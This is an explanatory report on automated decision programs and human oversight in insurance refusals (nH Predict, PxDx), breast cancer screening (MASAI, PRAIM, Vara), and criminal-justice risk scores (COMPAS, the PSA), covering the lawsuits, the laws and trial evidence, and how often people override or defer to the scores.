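The main lawsuit against UnitedHealth is named after Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing home after less than three weeks, while he was still relearning to balance. His family then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. UnitedHealth Group admits that it covered him only from 1 to 20 July, but denies that it ignored his records. The complaint's account of his care gives no nH Predict estimate, so it is weaker evidence on this point than Walter's file.

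In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he allowed the contract claims to continue. Those claims depend on whether "clinical services staff" and "physicians" made the decisions, as UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents. In March 2026 the Minnesota court ordered UnitedHealth to disclose how it designed, used and oversaw nH Predict, but not the program's data, rules or source code. A trial could therefore establish who made the decisions without establishing how accurate the program's estimates were.

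No court has yet decided whether nH Predict took the doctors' place. Under the Minnesota court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, the plaintiffs had until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent other patients, and the case would be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may slip because in September, according to the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026), the judge let UnitedHealth amend its answer, gave the plaintiffs another month for their expert evidence and asked both sides to propose new deadlines.

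The lawsuit over PxDx is at a similar stage in California. The Hospitalist reports that Cigna's members allege the company did not give their claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Minute Order* (2026) gives Cigna until 23 December 2026 to oppose the members' request to represent a wider group. Humana, another insurer that used NaviHealth, faces a separate proposed class action in Kentucky and denies liability in *Defendant's Answer and Affirmative Defenses to Plaintiffs' First Amended Complaint* (2025).

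### Why reversals on appeal are not an error rate

The plaintiffs in the Lokken case say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, based on their allegation that insurers or judges reverse more than 90% of the refusals that patients appeal. They also allege that about 0.2% of people appeal. If both figures were right, the reversals would provide almost no information about the other refusals.

Suppose an insurer refuses 10,000 claims. Twenty patients appeal, and 18 of them win. The reversal rate is 90%, but nobody has re-examined the other 9,980 refusals. The share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of those 9,980 were correct, to 99.98%, if none were.

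Patients who appeal are not typical. Some have unusually strong cases or unusually determined relatives. Millam's daughter made about 100 phone calls. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, fought a PxDx refusal of a $350 vitamin D test for months until an outside reviewer overturned it. The sickest patients may have the least strength to appeal, even if their grounds are the best. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx refusal, according to ProPublica.

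A reversal also doesn't always mean that the refusal was wrong. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth usually defaults or pays when a case reaches a judge, and a default or payment doesn't test the medical evidence. Results can change over time, too. Glennette Kell, another plaintiff, won an appeal in September 2023 and lost one in October, during the same nursing home stay and before the same outside reviewer. Finally, an appeal tests the refusal rather than the estimate, so if a doctor ignores a bad estimate and extends the patient's coverage, the mistake won't appear in any appeal record.

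The 0.2% comes from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, not Medicare Advantage. UnitedHealth Group disputes the reversal figures and says the 90% appears to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market. A high reversal rate is still a good reason to investigate, but to measure errors, clinicians who have not seen the estimate would need to audit a random sample of refusals.

UnitedHealth refused 8.7% of post-acute claims in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022, according to a Senate report cited in *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026). However, NaviHealth's staff and procedures arrived in July 2019 along with its program, nH Predict, so the rise can't be attributed to the program alone. Post-acute care also includes rehabilitation hospitals, where UnitedHealth says NaviHealth does not use the program.

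### What the new laws reserve to a clinician

Three state laws, the federal rules for Medicare Advantage and a federal pilot all leave room for a program to approve care, but they allow only people to refuse it on medical grounds. California's SB 1120 took effect in January 2025, Texas's SB 815 in September 2025 and Arizona's HB 2175 in July 2026. The Medicare Advantage rules have applied to coverage since January 2024. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began the pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), in six states in January 2026.

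| Rule | What a program may do | What it reserves to a clinician | Standard for the clinician's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Approve or assist, using the patient's own information and not group data alone | Denying, delaying or modifying care as medically unnecessary | Consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Approve, or advise on a refusal | Refusing a claim or prior authorisation as medically unnecessary | Review each case individually, use independent medical judgement and do not rely solely on another source's recommendation |
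| Texas SB 815 | Approve, do administrative work or detect fraud | Refusing care; a program may not make that decision "wholly or partly" | No new standard, but the state may audit the insurer's use of programs |
| Medicare Advantage rules | Assist, including by predicting a length of stay | Refusing care as medically unnecessary | Have relevant expertise and apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient |
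| WISeR | Screen requests and support approvals | Finding that a request does not meet Medicare's coverage rules | Apply Medicare's existing coverage rules; CMS monitors the companies' performance |

Maryland's HB 820 largely follows California's law but also requires insurers to review a program's performance at least every quarter. Nebraska's LB 77 is weaker because it only forbids insurers from using a program as the "sole basis" for a refusal.

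California's standard would rule out PxDx as ProPublica described it, because nobody can consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds. The law also covers reviews after treatment, so Cigna could not avoid it by arguing that the patient had already had the test. Arizona's requirement of an individual review should also rule out signing denials in batches. But the word "solely" leaves a gap, because a medical director who cites an estimate of 16.6 days and one line from the nurse's notes has not relied solely on the estimate.

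The Texas wording is stricter, and its effect depends on what counts as "partly" making a decision. Drafting the refusal probably counts, while only setting the date of the review probably doesn't, even though that date can affect whether the patient keeps her coverage.

None of these state laws would have protected Walter, because federal law generally overrides state rules on Medicare Advantage coverage. States also have little power over health plans that employers fund themselves. Federal rules address her situation more directly. In guidance from February 2024, CMS said an insurer may use a program to predict the length of a nursing home stay but may not end coverage on that prediction alone. The insurer must reassess the patient before it sends notice that coverage will end. It may use the prediction to schedule the reassessment, as UnitedHealth says it does.

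These rules are more specific about who must decide, and what that person must consider, than about how well the person decides. None sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, and none forbids an insurer from rewarding staff for agreeing with a program. Maryland's quarterly checks cover the program's performance, but a program can perform well on average while reviewers miss most of its mistakes. An insurer could give every file to a qualified doctor, judge that doctor by how closely patients' stays matched the program's estimates, and still comply with much of this wording.

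WISeR tests prior authorisation in traditional Medicare, which had required it for few services. Private technology companies screen requests for selected treatments, such as skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. A provider whose request fails can resubmit it as often as necessary, or provide the treatment and face a review before payment. Those are useful protections, but CMS pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for their performance on quality measures. Clinicians must make every refusal, and they work for, or under contract to, a company that earns more when they refuse. NaviHealth had offered insurers a similar arrangement, managing patients' care after hospital for a share of the savings.

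## Breast cancer screening: a risk score that sets how many doctors look

European breast cancer screening programmes usually require two clinicians to look at a case, while the laws on insurance refusals require one. Two radiologists, doctors who specialise in medical images, independently read each woman's mammogram (X-ray images of her breasts). In Germany, if either radiologist finds something suspicious, both discuss the case with a senior colleague. If the suspicion remains, the clinic recalls the woman for further tests.

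A second reader finds cancers that the first misses, but nearly all of the work is reading images of healthy women. Radiologists are scarce in many countries, and several programmes are extending screening to more age groups. Some programmes have therefore turned to software that scores each mammogram for the risk of cancer.

Researchers can measure the errors of these programs unusually well because many missed cancers later cause symptoms or show up at the next screening. By contrast, nobody finds out whether a refused visitor would have left Canada.

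### One reader for most scans, two for the riskiest

The largest randomised test of such a program is the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). It took place at four sites in southwest Sweden, according to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025), one of the trial's reports. A program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and scans that scored 10 went to two. The radiologists saw the score for every scan and, for scores of 8 or higher, marks on the areas the program had picked out.

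The same score therefore belongs to two tiers. It is enough on its own to set how many radiologists read the scan, because nobody reconsiders that choice case by case. A radiologist always decides whether to recall the woman, using the score only as advice.

About a tenth of scans get the top score, so out of 100,000 scans, 10,000 need two readings and 90,000 need one. That makes 110,000 readings instead of the usual 200,000, or 45% fewer. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), a British study, cites an average of 59 seconds per reading. At that speed, the 90,000 readings saved would take radiologists about 1,475 hours.

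The plan depends on most cancers being in the top tenth. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening. The other 13% or so would have had only one reader. A newer version put 93.5% in the top group, so a clinic that updates its software also changes which women get a second reader.

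### MASAI's results

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with the program or to standard double reading, and later excluded 19. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates and workload in the table come from an expert panel's paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

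| | Standard double reading | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings, relative to double reading | 100% | 56% |

The program did not cause more false alarms. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. Doctors recalled slightly more women with the program (2.2% against 2.0%), but they also found more cancers.

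The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. Some were visible on the scan but missed, and others grew later. A program that sent the wrong women's scans to a single reader would probably raise this rate.

The researchers had decided in advance to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher than with double reading. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher. The program therefore narrowly met this standard, but the trial doesn't establish that it reduces interval cancers. The rates correspond to about 82 women with interval cancers in the program's group and 93 in the double-reading group. The program's group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones, but Gommers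 and colleagues present these differences only as descriptive.

Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the program's group, but that group had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers therefore probably would not have appeared within two years. Radiologists might have found many of them at the next screening, when they would have been larger. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them was overdiagnosis and led to needless treatment. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but it will take longer follow-up to know how many of these women were better off.

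The trial also tested the marks together with the shift of second readings to the riskiest scans, so its results can't separate the effects of the two. A clinic that copied the sorting but left out the marks could not count on the same results.

### PRAIM: a larger study without random assignment

Germany's PRAIM study compared double reading with and without a program from the Berlin company Vara, covering 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Bunk is Vara's chief technology officer. Two radiologists still read every scan, so the study did not test MASAI's way of saving work.

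Vara's program tagged 56.7% of scans as "normal" because it rated them clearly unsuspicious. It also has a "safety net" for the 1.5% it rated most suspicious. The radiologist first reads these scans without help. If the radiologist calls one unsuspicious, the program shows an alert and the location of the suspected area, and the radiologist decides whether to reconsider.

Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Overall, after statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same number of women either way.

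The adjustment matters a great deal because nobody assigned the scans at random. Radiologists chose whether to use Vara's viewer for each scan, and they could see the "normal" tags in their worklist first. Some read the "normal" scans in Vara's viewer and switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer at first could not enlarge all four images at once. The group without the program therefore got more of the suspicious scans. The unadjusted detection rates were much closer, at 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000.

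The researchers discovered this during the study and changed their analysis. They gave most weight to comparisons in which the same pair of radiologists had read similar scans both ways. This was sensible, and the result held up under several alternative methods. But unlike random assignment, it can't account for differences the researchers didn't know about.

The increase of one detected cancer per 1,000 women included about 0.6 per 1,000 cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some of these would never become invasive. The increase in invasive cancers was about 0.4 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. The study had no interval-cancer results yet, so MASAI is better evidence that this kind of program does not leave more cancers undetected.

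### Scans that no doctor reads

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every scan. The next step is to let the program's "normal" result be enough to close the lowest-risk cases. In terms of the two-threshold rule, the clinic sets a threshold below which even one radiologist's reading is not worthwhile.

*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) provides data for estimating how many cancers this would miss. The researchers ran Vara's program on old scans from Norway's screening programme, in which two radiologists had read every scan and found 5,977 cancers. If nobody had read the 70% of scans with the lowest scores, 107 of those cancers would have gone undetected at that screening. Dividing 107 by all 1,017,208 scans gives 10.5 missed cancers per 100,000 scans. The same calculation works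 for the other thresholds they tested.

| Share of scans left unread | Cancers missed per 100,000 scans | Further scans left unread for each further cancer missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.1 | about 24,000 |
| 70% | 10.5 | about 2,400 |
| 80% | 19.7 | about 1,100 |
| 90% | 41.6 | about 460 |

The last column is the useful one for choosing a threshold. Under double reading, raising the share of exams left unread from 50% to 70% saves another 40,000 readings per 100,000 women and misses about eight more cancers. Raising it from 80% to 90% saves another 20,000 readings and misses about 22 more cancers.

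These figures count only cancers that the radiologists had found. Another 625 interval cancers were among the 70% of scans with the lowest scores, but the radiologists had not caught those, so leaving the scans unread would not have made detection worse. But of the 107 cancers the program would have missed, 12 had been rated at least moderately suspicious by both radiologists independently. Those 12 women would have received a clear result if the program's score had been used alone.

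PRAIM gives a similar estimate. Radiologists found 45 cancers among the scans tagged "normal", or 9.7 per 100,000 women screened. Finding them took about 524,000 readings. Radiologists using the program spent an average of 39 seconds on each such scan, and at that rate the readings would take roughly 126 hours per cancer found. Radiologists also recalled 3,067 women with "normal" scans, or 68 for each cancer found, compared with about seven in the study as a whole.

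Whether 126 hours is too much to spend on finding one cancer depends on what the radiologists would otherwise do. If they would examine recalled women sooner, or make it possible to screen women in their forties, leaving the scans unread might well save more lives. If the clinic instead employs fewer radiologists, leaving the scans unread saves money but harms the women whose cancers are missed.

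Eisemann and colleagues estimate that detection would still be 16.7% higher than under standard double reading if nobody read the "normal" scans, because the safety net finds more cancers than the unread scans lose. But a clinic can use the safety net and still read every scan. The benefits of leaving the "normal" scans unread therefore have to justify the cancers missed, without counting the extra cancers the safety net finds.

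Keeping one reader may achieve much of the same reduction in readings. De Vries and colleagues studied 10,889 women in Scotland, using a different program. They simulated an arrangement in which the program replaces the second reader only if it agrees with the first that the woman needs no recall. This reduced the number of readings by 37% and still detected all 106 cancers that routine screening had found. But with so few cancers, a true loss of 2% or 3% could easily have gone unnoticed, and the Norwegian loss from leaving 70% of scans unread was 1.8%. The simulation also assumed that the first reader would be just as careful without a colleague as second reader.

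The share of cancers missed is somewhat higher with newer three-dimensional mammograms. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a Norwegian study of 30,724 such scans in which a program could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

### The first approval, in September 2026

Vara's program became the first in the world to receive a CE mark for reporting screening mammograms as normal without a radiologist. The program needs this mark to be sold in the EU. MedTech Dive reports that it is a Class IIb device, meaning medium to high risk. The approval covers only organised screening, not women who see a doctor about symptoms, and at least one radiologist must still read every scan the program does not clear.

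The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that Vara presents PRAIM as the basis for the approval, although radiologists in PRAIM read every scan. The objection is fair, because the estimates for unread scans were calculated from scans that doctors did read, and no large trial has yet followed women whose scans nobody read.

Vara does not expect programmes to adopt the new mode immediately. National guidelines set how many radiologists must read a scan, and Germany's binding guideline requires two. Data protection law may be another obstacle. A "normal" letter that no doctor has checked could well be a solely automated decision based on health data under Article 22 of the GDPR, so a programme might need explicit consent or a law that permits such decisions.

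Vara's answer to the risk of declining accuracy is a monitoring system called ATMON. It tracks changes in X-ray equipment, cancer detection and recall rates at each site, and returns the site to full human reading if these move outside set limits. It should catch a badly miscalibrated machine but is less likely to catch a gradual rise in missed cancers. At a site that screens 20,000 women a year, leaving 70% of scans unread would mean missing about two cancers, while chance alone can easily move the annual total of about 118 by ten or more in either direction.

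Radiologists could instead read a random sample of the cleared scans, as in the audits of automated benefit claims described earlier. But errors are so rare that radiologists would have to read about 10,000 cleared scans, and find no visible cancer in any of them, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 3 in 10,000 contain one. One site would need a year or more to collect that many, so several sites would have to pool their results.

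The EU's AI Act will also require human oversight of such devices, but only from 2 August 2028, according to The Next Web.

### Radiologists who follow bad advice and neglect good advice

For scans that radiologists still read, the benefit depends on how they use the program's output. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested what happens when the program is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI program, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

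Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. A clinic therefore can't rely on expertise to correct for a bad suggestion.

The experiment probably exaggerates the danger in a real clinic. Nearly a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, no patient's health was at stake, and a rating one step away from the correct one would not always change a woman's care. MASAI is better evidence on the overall effect. Its radiologists saw the risk scores, so some may have trusted a low score on a scan that showed cancer. Any cancers they missed for that reason are already counted in the interval-cancer rate, which did not rise. Automation bias may still have delayed some women's diagnoses, but the program's benefits elsewhere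 at least made up for those delays.

PRAIM allows a rough check for the same bias. Among scans tagged "normal", radiologists found about 13 cancers per 100,000 when at least one of them used Vara's viewer and about 23 when neither did. This suggests over-reliance on the tag, but radiologists also recalled slightly more of these women when using the viewer (1.2% against 1.1%), whereas over-reliance would be expected to lower recalls. The difference in detection may not mean much, because there were only 45 cancers in total and radiologists chose which scans to read in which viewer.

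A clinic can reduce the bias by controlling when radiologists see the program's result. PRAIM's safety net appears only after the radiologist has called a scan unsuspicious. In the Scottish study, radiologists saw the program's result only if it recommended a recall and both of the usual readers, after any discussion, had decided against one. They reviewed 1,345 such cases and did not simply approve the program's recommendations. They recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers. They had good reason for more than half of their dismissals, because the woman's earlier mammograms showed that nothing notable had changed.

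Radiologists can also give a program too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), professional radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, with and without a program's predictions. The program was more accurate than almost two thirds of them, but seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved their accuracy when they were confident and reduced it when they were uncertain.

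Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the program's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same image. Earlier theoretical work had warned about this double counting. The radiologists took longer over each case when they had the predictions, but their results did not improve on average.

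Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training or better design can correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give each case either to the program or to a radiologist, and rarely to both. An invented example shows why. Suppose a program is confident about 600 of 1,000 X-rays and unsure about 400, with these error rates:

| | Program alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with the program |
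|---|---|---|---|
| 600 cases where the program is confident | 2% | 4% | 3% |
| 400 cases where it is unsure | 20% | 12% | 14% |

Radiologists working alone on all 1,000 cases make 72 errors, and with the program's help they make 74. If the program decides the first group and radiologists decide the second without seeing its predictions, they make 60 errors in total, and radiologists read 600 fewer images.

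Clearing low-risk mammograms automatically follows the same logic. That logic is also a reason to worry about the safety net, since radiologists who undervalue good predictions will dismiss some alerts they should accept. In PRAIM, they rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 alerts they saw. Eisemann and colleagues do not yet know how many of the women in those cases had cancer, and plan to find out from two to three years of follow-up.

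But in screening, a missed cancer does far more harm than a needless recall, so average error is not the only thing that matters. The chest X-ray experiment also compared one radiologist with the same radiologist plus a program, while MASAI compared two radiologists with a program that set how many radiologists read each scan. MASAI's results are a strong reason not to apply the chest X-ray experiment's conclusion too broadly, because one radiologist who saw a score and marks, with a second for the riskiest scans, did at least as well as two radiologists working without the program.

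### When US law treats the software as a medical device

American regulators start from a different distinction: whether a clinician can check the software's reasoning. Under a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as guidelines.
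- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it revised in January 2026. To review a recommendation independently, clinicians need a plain-language explanation of what data the software uses and how it reaches the recommendation. Before the revision, the FDA expected software outside device regulation to offer a list of options. It now does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

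A program that recommends yearly scans for a woman with a known genetic risk, and shows her doctor the guideline behind the advice, would probably not be regulated as a medical device. Transpara and Vara would be, because they analyse images, even though a radiologist can look at the same mammogram. This is reasonable, since the radiologist cannot see from the image why a neural network scored it 10 rather than 4.

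The independent-review condition requires only that clinicians be able to check a recommendation. A doctor with the guideline on the screen may still accept the advice without reading the guideline. The UK regulator's draft tests for human involvement have the same weakness.

A program that is a medical device can do more than give advice. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines images of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes and gives a result that no clinician interprets. A developer could seek similar permission for mammograms, but US mammography rules have long required a qualified physician to interpret each one. American clinics also typically have only one doctor read each mammogram, so a program could reduce the number of readings there only by replacing that doctor.

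## Risk scores for judges and child-welfare screeners: advice that officials can override

Many American courts and child-protection agencies give officials a computed risk score but leave the decision to them. A judge may see an estimate of how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, and a social worker may see an estimate of how likely a child is to end up in foster care. Officials often depart from these scores, and several studies have measured the results.

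### A score the judge may consider but not rely on

Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges: trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that rates the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10 using a defendant's criminal file and an interview. Loomis scored high on all three COMPAS scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores. The two sentences came to eleven years, six of them in confinement.

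Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process for three reasons. The company that makes COMPAS treats its formula as a trade secret, so he could not check whether his scores were accurate. The scores also described people with records like his rather than Loomis himself, and they took his sex into account. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) rejected all three arguments but restricted how judges may use the scores.

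Under the ruling, a judge may not use a COMPAS score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. A judge may consider the score when deciding whether the offender can be supervised safely in the community, as long as the score alone does not determine the decision. The judge must also name other factors that independently support the sentence.

Those two questions are hard to keep apart. A judge who concludes that someone can't be supervised safely in the community will usually send that person to prison, so a score that influences the first decision also influences the second. The demand for independent support is also hard to meet, because the score adds nothing if the other factors already justify the sentence, and if they don't, the score has determined the sentence, which the court forbids. The score is easier to use for choosing the conditions of supervision,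 such as drug testing or electronic monitoring, which the court also allows.

The sentencing judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the higher court accepted this. The statement is weak evidence, because the judge had listed the scores among the reasons for ruling out probation, and people can't reliably tell how much a number influenced them. However, Loomis's lawyer conceded that there would have been no challenge to the sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS.

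Two justices wrote separately. Chief Justice Roggensack clarified that a judge may "consider" the score but not "rely" on it. Justice Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She added that the court had not understood COMPAS and had turned down the company's request to file a brief about it.

Reports containing the scores must now include warnings to judges that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups, and that some studies have raised questions about racial bias. Until the tool has been validated on Wisconsin's population, the reports must also disclose that it hasn't been. These warnings call for caution but don't specify how far a judge should discount a particular score. Wisconsin's corrections department was more specific with its own staff, whom it expected to disagree with a risk assessment in about 10% of cases.

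### How the Public Safety Assessment works

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is much easier to inspect than COMPAS. Judges use it soon after an arrest, when they decide whether to release someone before trial. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) reports that the foundation built the tool from 1.5 million cases in about 300 jurisdictions.

APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide from a project that supports courts using the tool, lists nine factors: the person's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending, earlier convictions for misdemeanours, felonies and violent crimes, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. The tool uses different combinations of them to predict whether the person will miss a court date, be arrested again, or be arrested for a violent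 crime. The first two predictions are scores from 1 to 6, and the third is a flag that is present or absent.

A defendant can work out the points by hand. Suppose a man of 22 is arrested for shoplifting while another charge is pending, and he has one misdemeanour conviction and missed a court date last year. Under the *PSA Scoring Grids* published by NACDL, an association of defence lawyers, he gets four points towards the score for missing court: one for the pending charge, one for the conviction and two for the missed date. He gets seven points towards the score for a new arrest, but two of those are for being under 23, so the same record would give him five after his next birthday.

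The scores do not use race or sex. They also leave out the defendant's job, housing and reason for missing court, which the judge can ask about. Each area writes its own policy for turning the scores into release conditions, so two courts can treat the same scores differently.

### The Dane County trial

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) tested whether the PSA changed a judge's decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. They describe the study as the first field experiment of its kind. At a first hearing, the judge either released the person on a "signature bond", which requires no deposit, or set cash bail. The PSA's scores, combined with local rules, produced a recommendation for one or the other. The judge saw the scores and the recommendation only in randomly chosen cases.

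Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. They could compute the recommendation in every case, so they could also compare it with the decisions a judge made without seeing it.

| | Judge did not see the PSA (943 cases) | Judge saw the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
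| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| PSA recommended cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| PSA recommended a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Agreement rose from about 70% to about 75% when the judge saw the PSA, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The judge set cash bail in about a quarter of cases with or without the PSA, so it seems to have slightly changed who got cash bail but barely changed how many people did.

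The judge saw the recommendations and still rejected 48% of those for cash bail, but only 11% of those for a signature bond. These rates show that the judge was not rubber-stamping the recommendations. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree 10% of the time, far less often than this judge did, although its figure was for other tools and decisions.

### Outcomes that nobody can observe

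Overriding the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is useful only if the judge is right more often than the PSA when they disagree. A court can't check this directly, because once the judge sets cash bail, nobody finds out what the person would have done if released without it. Some people pay and go free, but the risk of losing the money may change their behaviour. Others stay in jail, so they can't miss court or commit a crime outside.

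Studying only the people released on signature bonds does not solve this, because the judge picked them. Perhaps a woman with a high score went free because her employer came to court to vouch for her. She is probably less likely to disappear than other people with her score, so a check based on people like her would make the PSA seem to overstate risk.

Random assignment solves part of the problem. Take two randomly assigned groups of 1,000 arrestees, and let N be the number in each group who would return to court if released on a signature bond. Nobody knows N, but it should be about the same in both groups. Suppose the judge releases 750 people in each group, and 620 of them return in the group without the PSA and 630 in the group with it. The number who would have returned but got cash bail anyway is N − 620 in the first group and N − 630 in the second. Whatever N is, about ten fewer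 people got needless cash bail with the PSA. The number of released people who missed court also fell, from 130 to 120. This reasoning works only if showing the judge the PSA affects defendants solely through the judge's decision, which might not hold if, for instance, the judge told them their scores.

Ben-Michael and colleagues made this comparison with the real data and found no significant improvement. The judge made about the same share of wrong decisions with the PSA as without it, whether the researchers counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

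Nobody let the PSA decide cases alone, so the researchers could only work out a range for how well it would have done. The table shows a simplified version of their reasoning. Among people whose judge had not seen the PSA, the judge released 195 for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, and the records show whether they returned to court. The judge required cash bail from another 89 for whom the PSA recommended a signature bond, so nobody knows whether they would have returned on a signature bond. Suppose that 143 of the 195 returned to court. Following the PSA would have meant 143 needless cash bails and 52 fewer missed court dates, a net loss of 91 correct decisions. Even if the PSA had been right about all of the other 89, it would have made two fewer correct decisions than the judge.

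Ben-Michael and colleagues used a more refined version of this method and found that relying on the PSA alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did. The PSA showed no clear advantage in identifying people who would miss court or offend. For missed court dates, the data show the judge doing better if one needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as one missed date. They do not show the PSA doing better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100, though at many of the lower ratios they show no clear difference between the two.

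This way of counting errors favors leniency when the feared event is rare. About 5% of the people in the data went on to commit a new violent crime. If 50 people in 1,000 would commit one, releasing all 1,000 without bail produces 50 errors. A judge who sets bail for 250 of them makes at least 200 errors, because at most 50 of the 250 would have committed a violent crime. The PSA recommended cash bail more often than the judge imposed it, so it was bound to do badly on violent crime unless a missed violent crime counted for much more than an unnecessary bail order. The comparison for missed court dates is fairer because they are more common, at 18%.

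The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and used it to make the bail decisions. It too would have set cash bail needlessly more often than the judge did. This result is weak evidence about current models, and it doesn't show how a model would perform if given the information the judge heard in court.

These are interim results from about 40% of the cases in the trial, and a single judge made the decisions. Another judge might have followed the PSA more closely or overridden it less wisely.

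### Patterns in overrides: Virginia and Kentucky

Statewide records show that judges override risk scores more for some people than for others. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2022), the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia, which gave judges risk scores for felony sentencing. Judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to people who scored high and shorter ones to people who scored low. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell as a result.

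This is partly because Virginia's judges were lenient to young defendants despite their high scores. Young people reoffend more often, so their youth raises a score that predicts reoffending. Judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy because they consider young people less to blame. These overrides were mistakes if the only aim of a sentence is to prevent crime, but a sentence is also supposed to reflect what someone deserves, which a prediction of reoffending does not measure.

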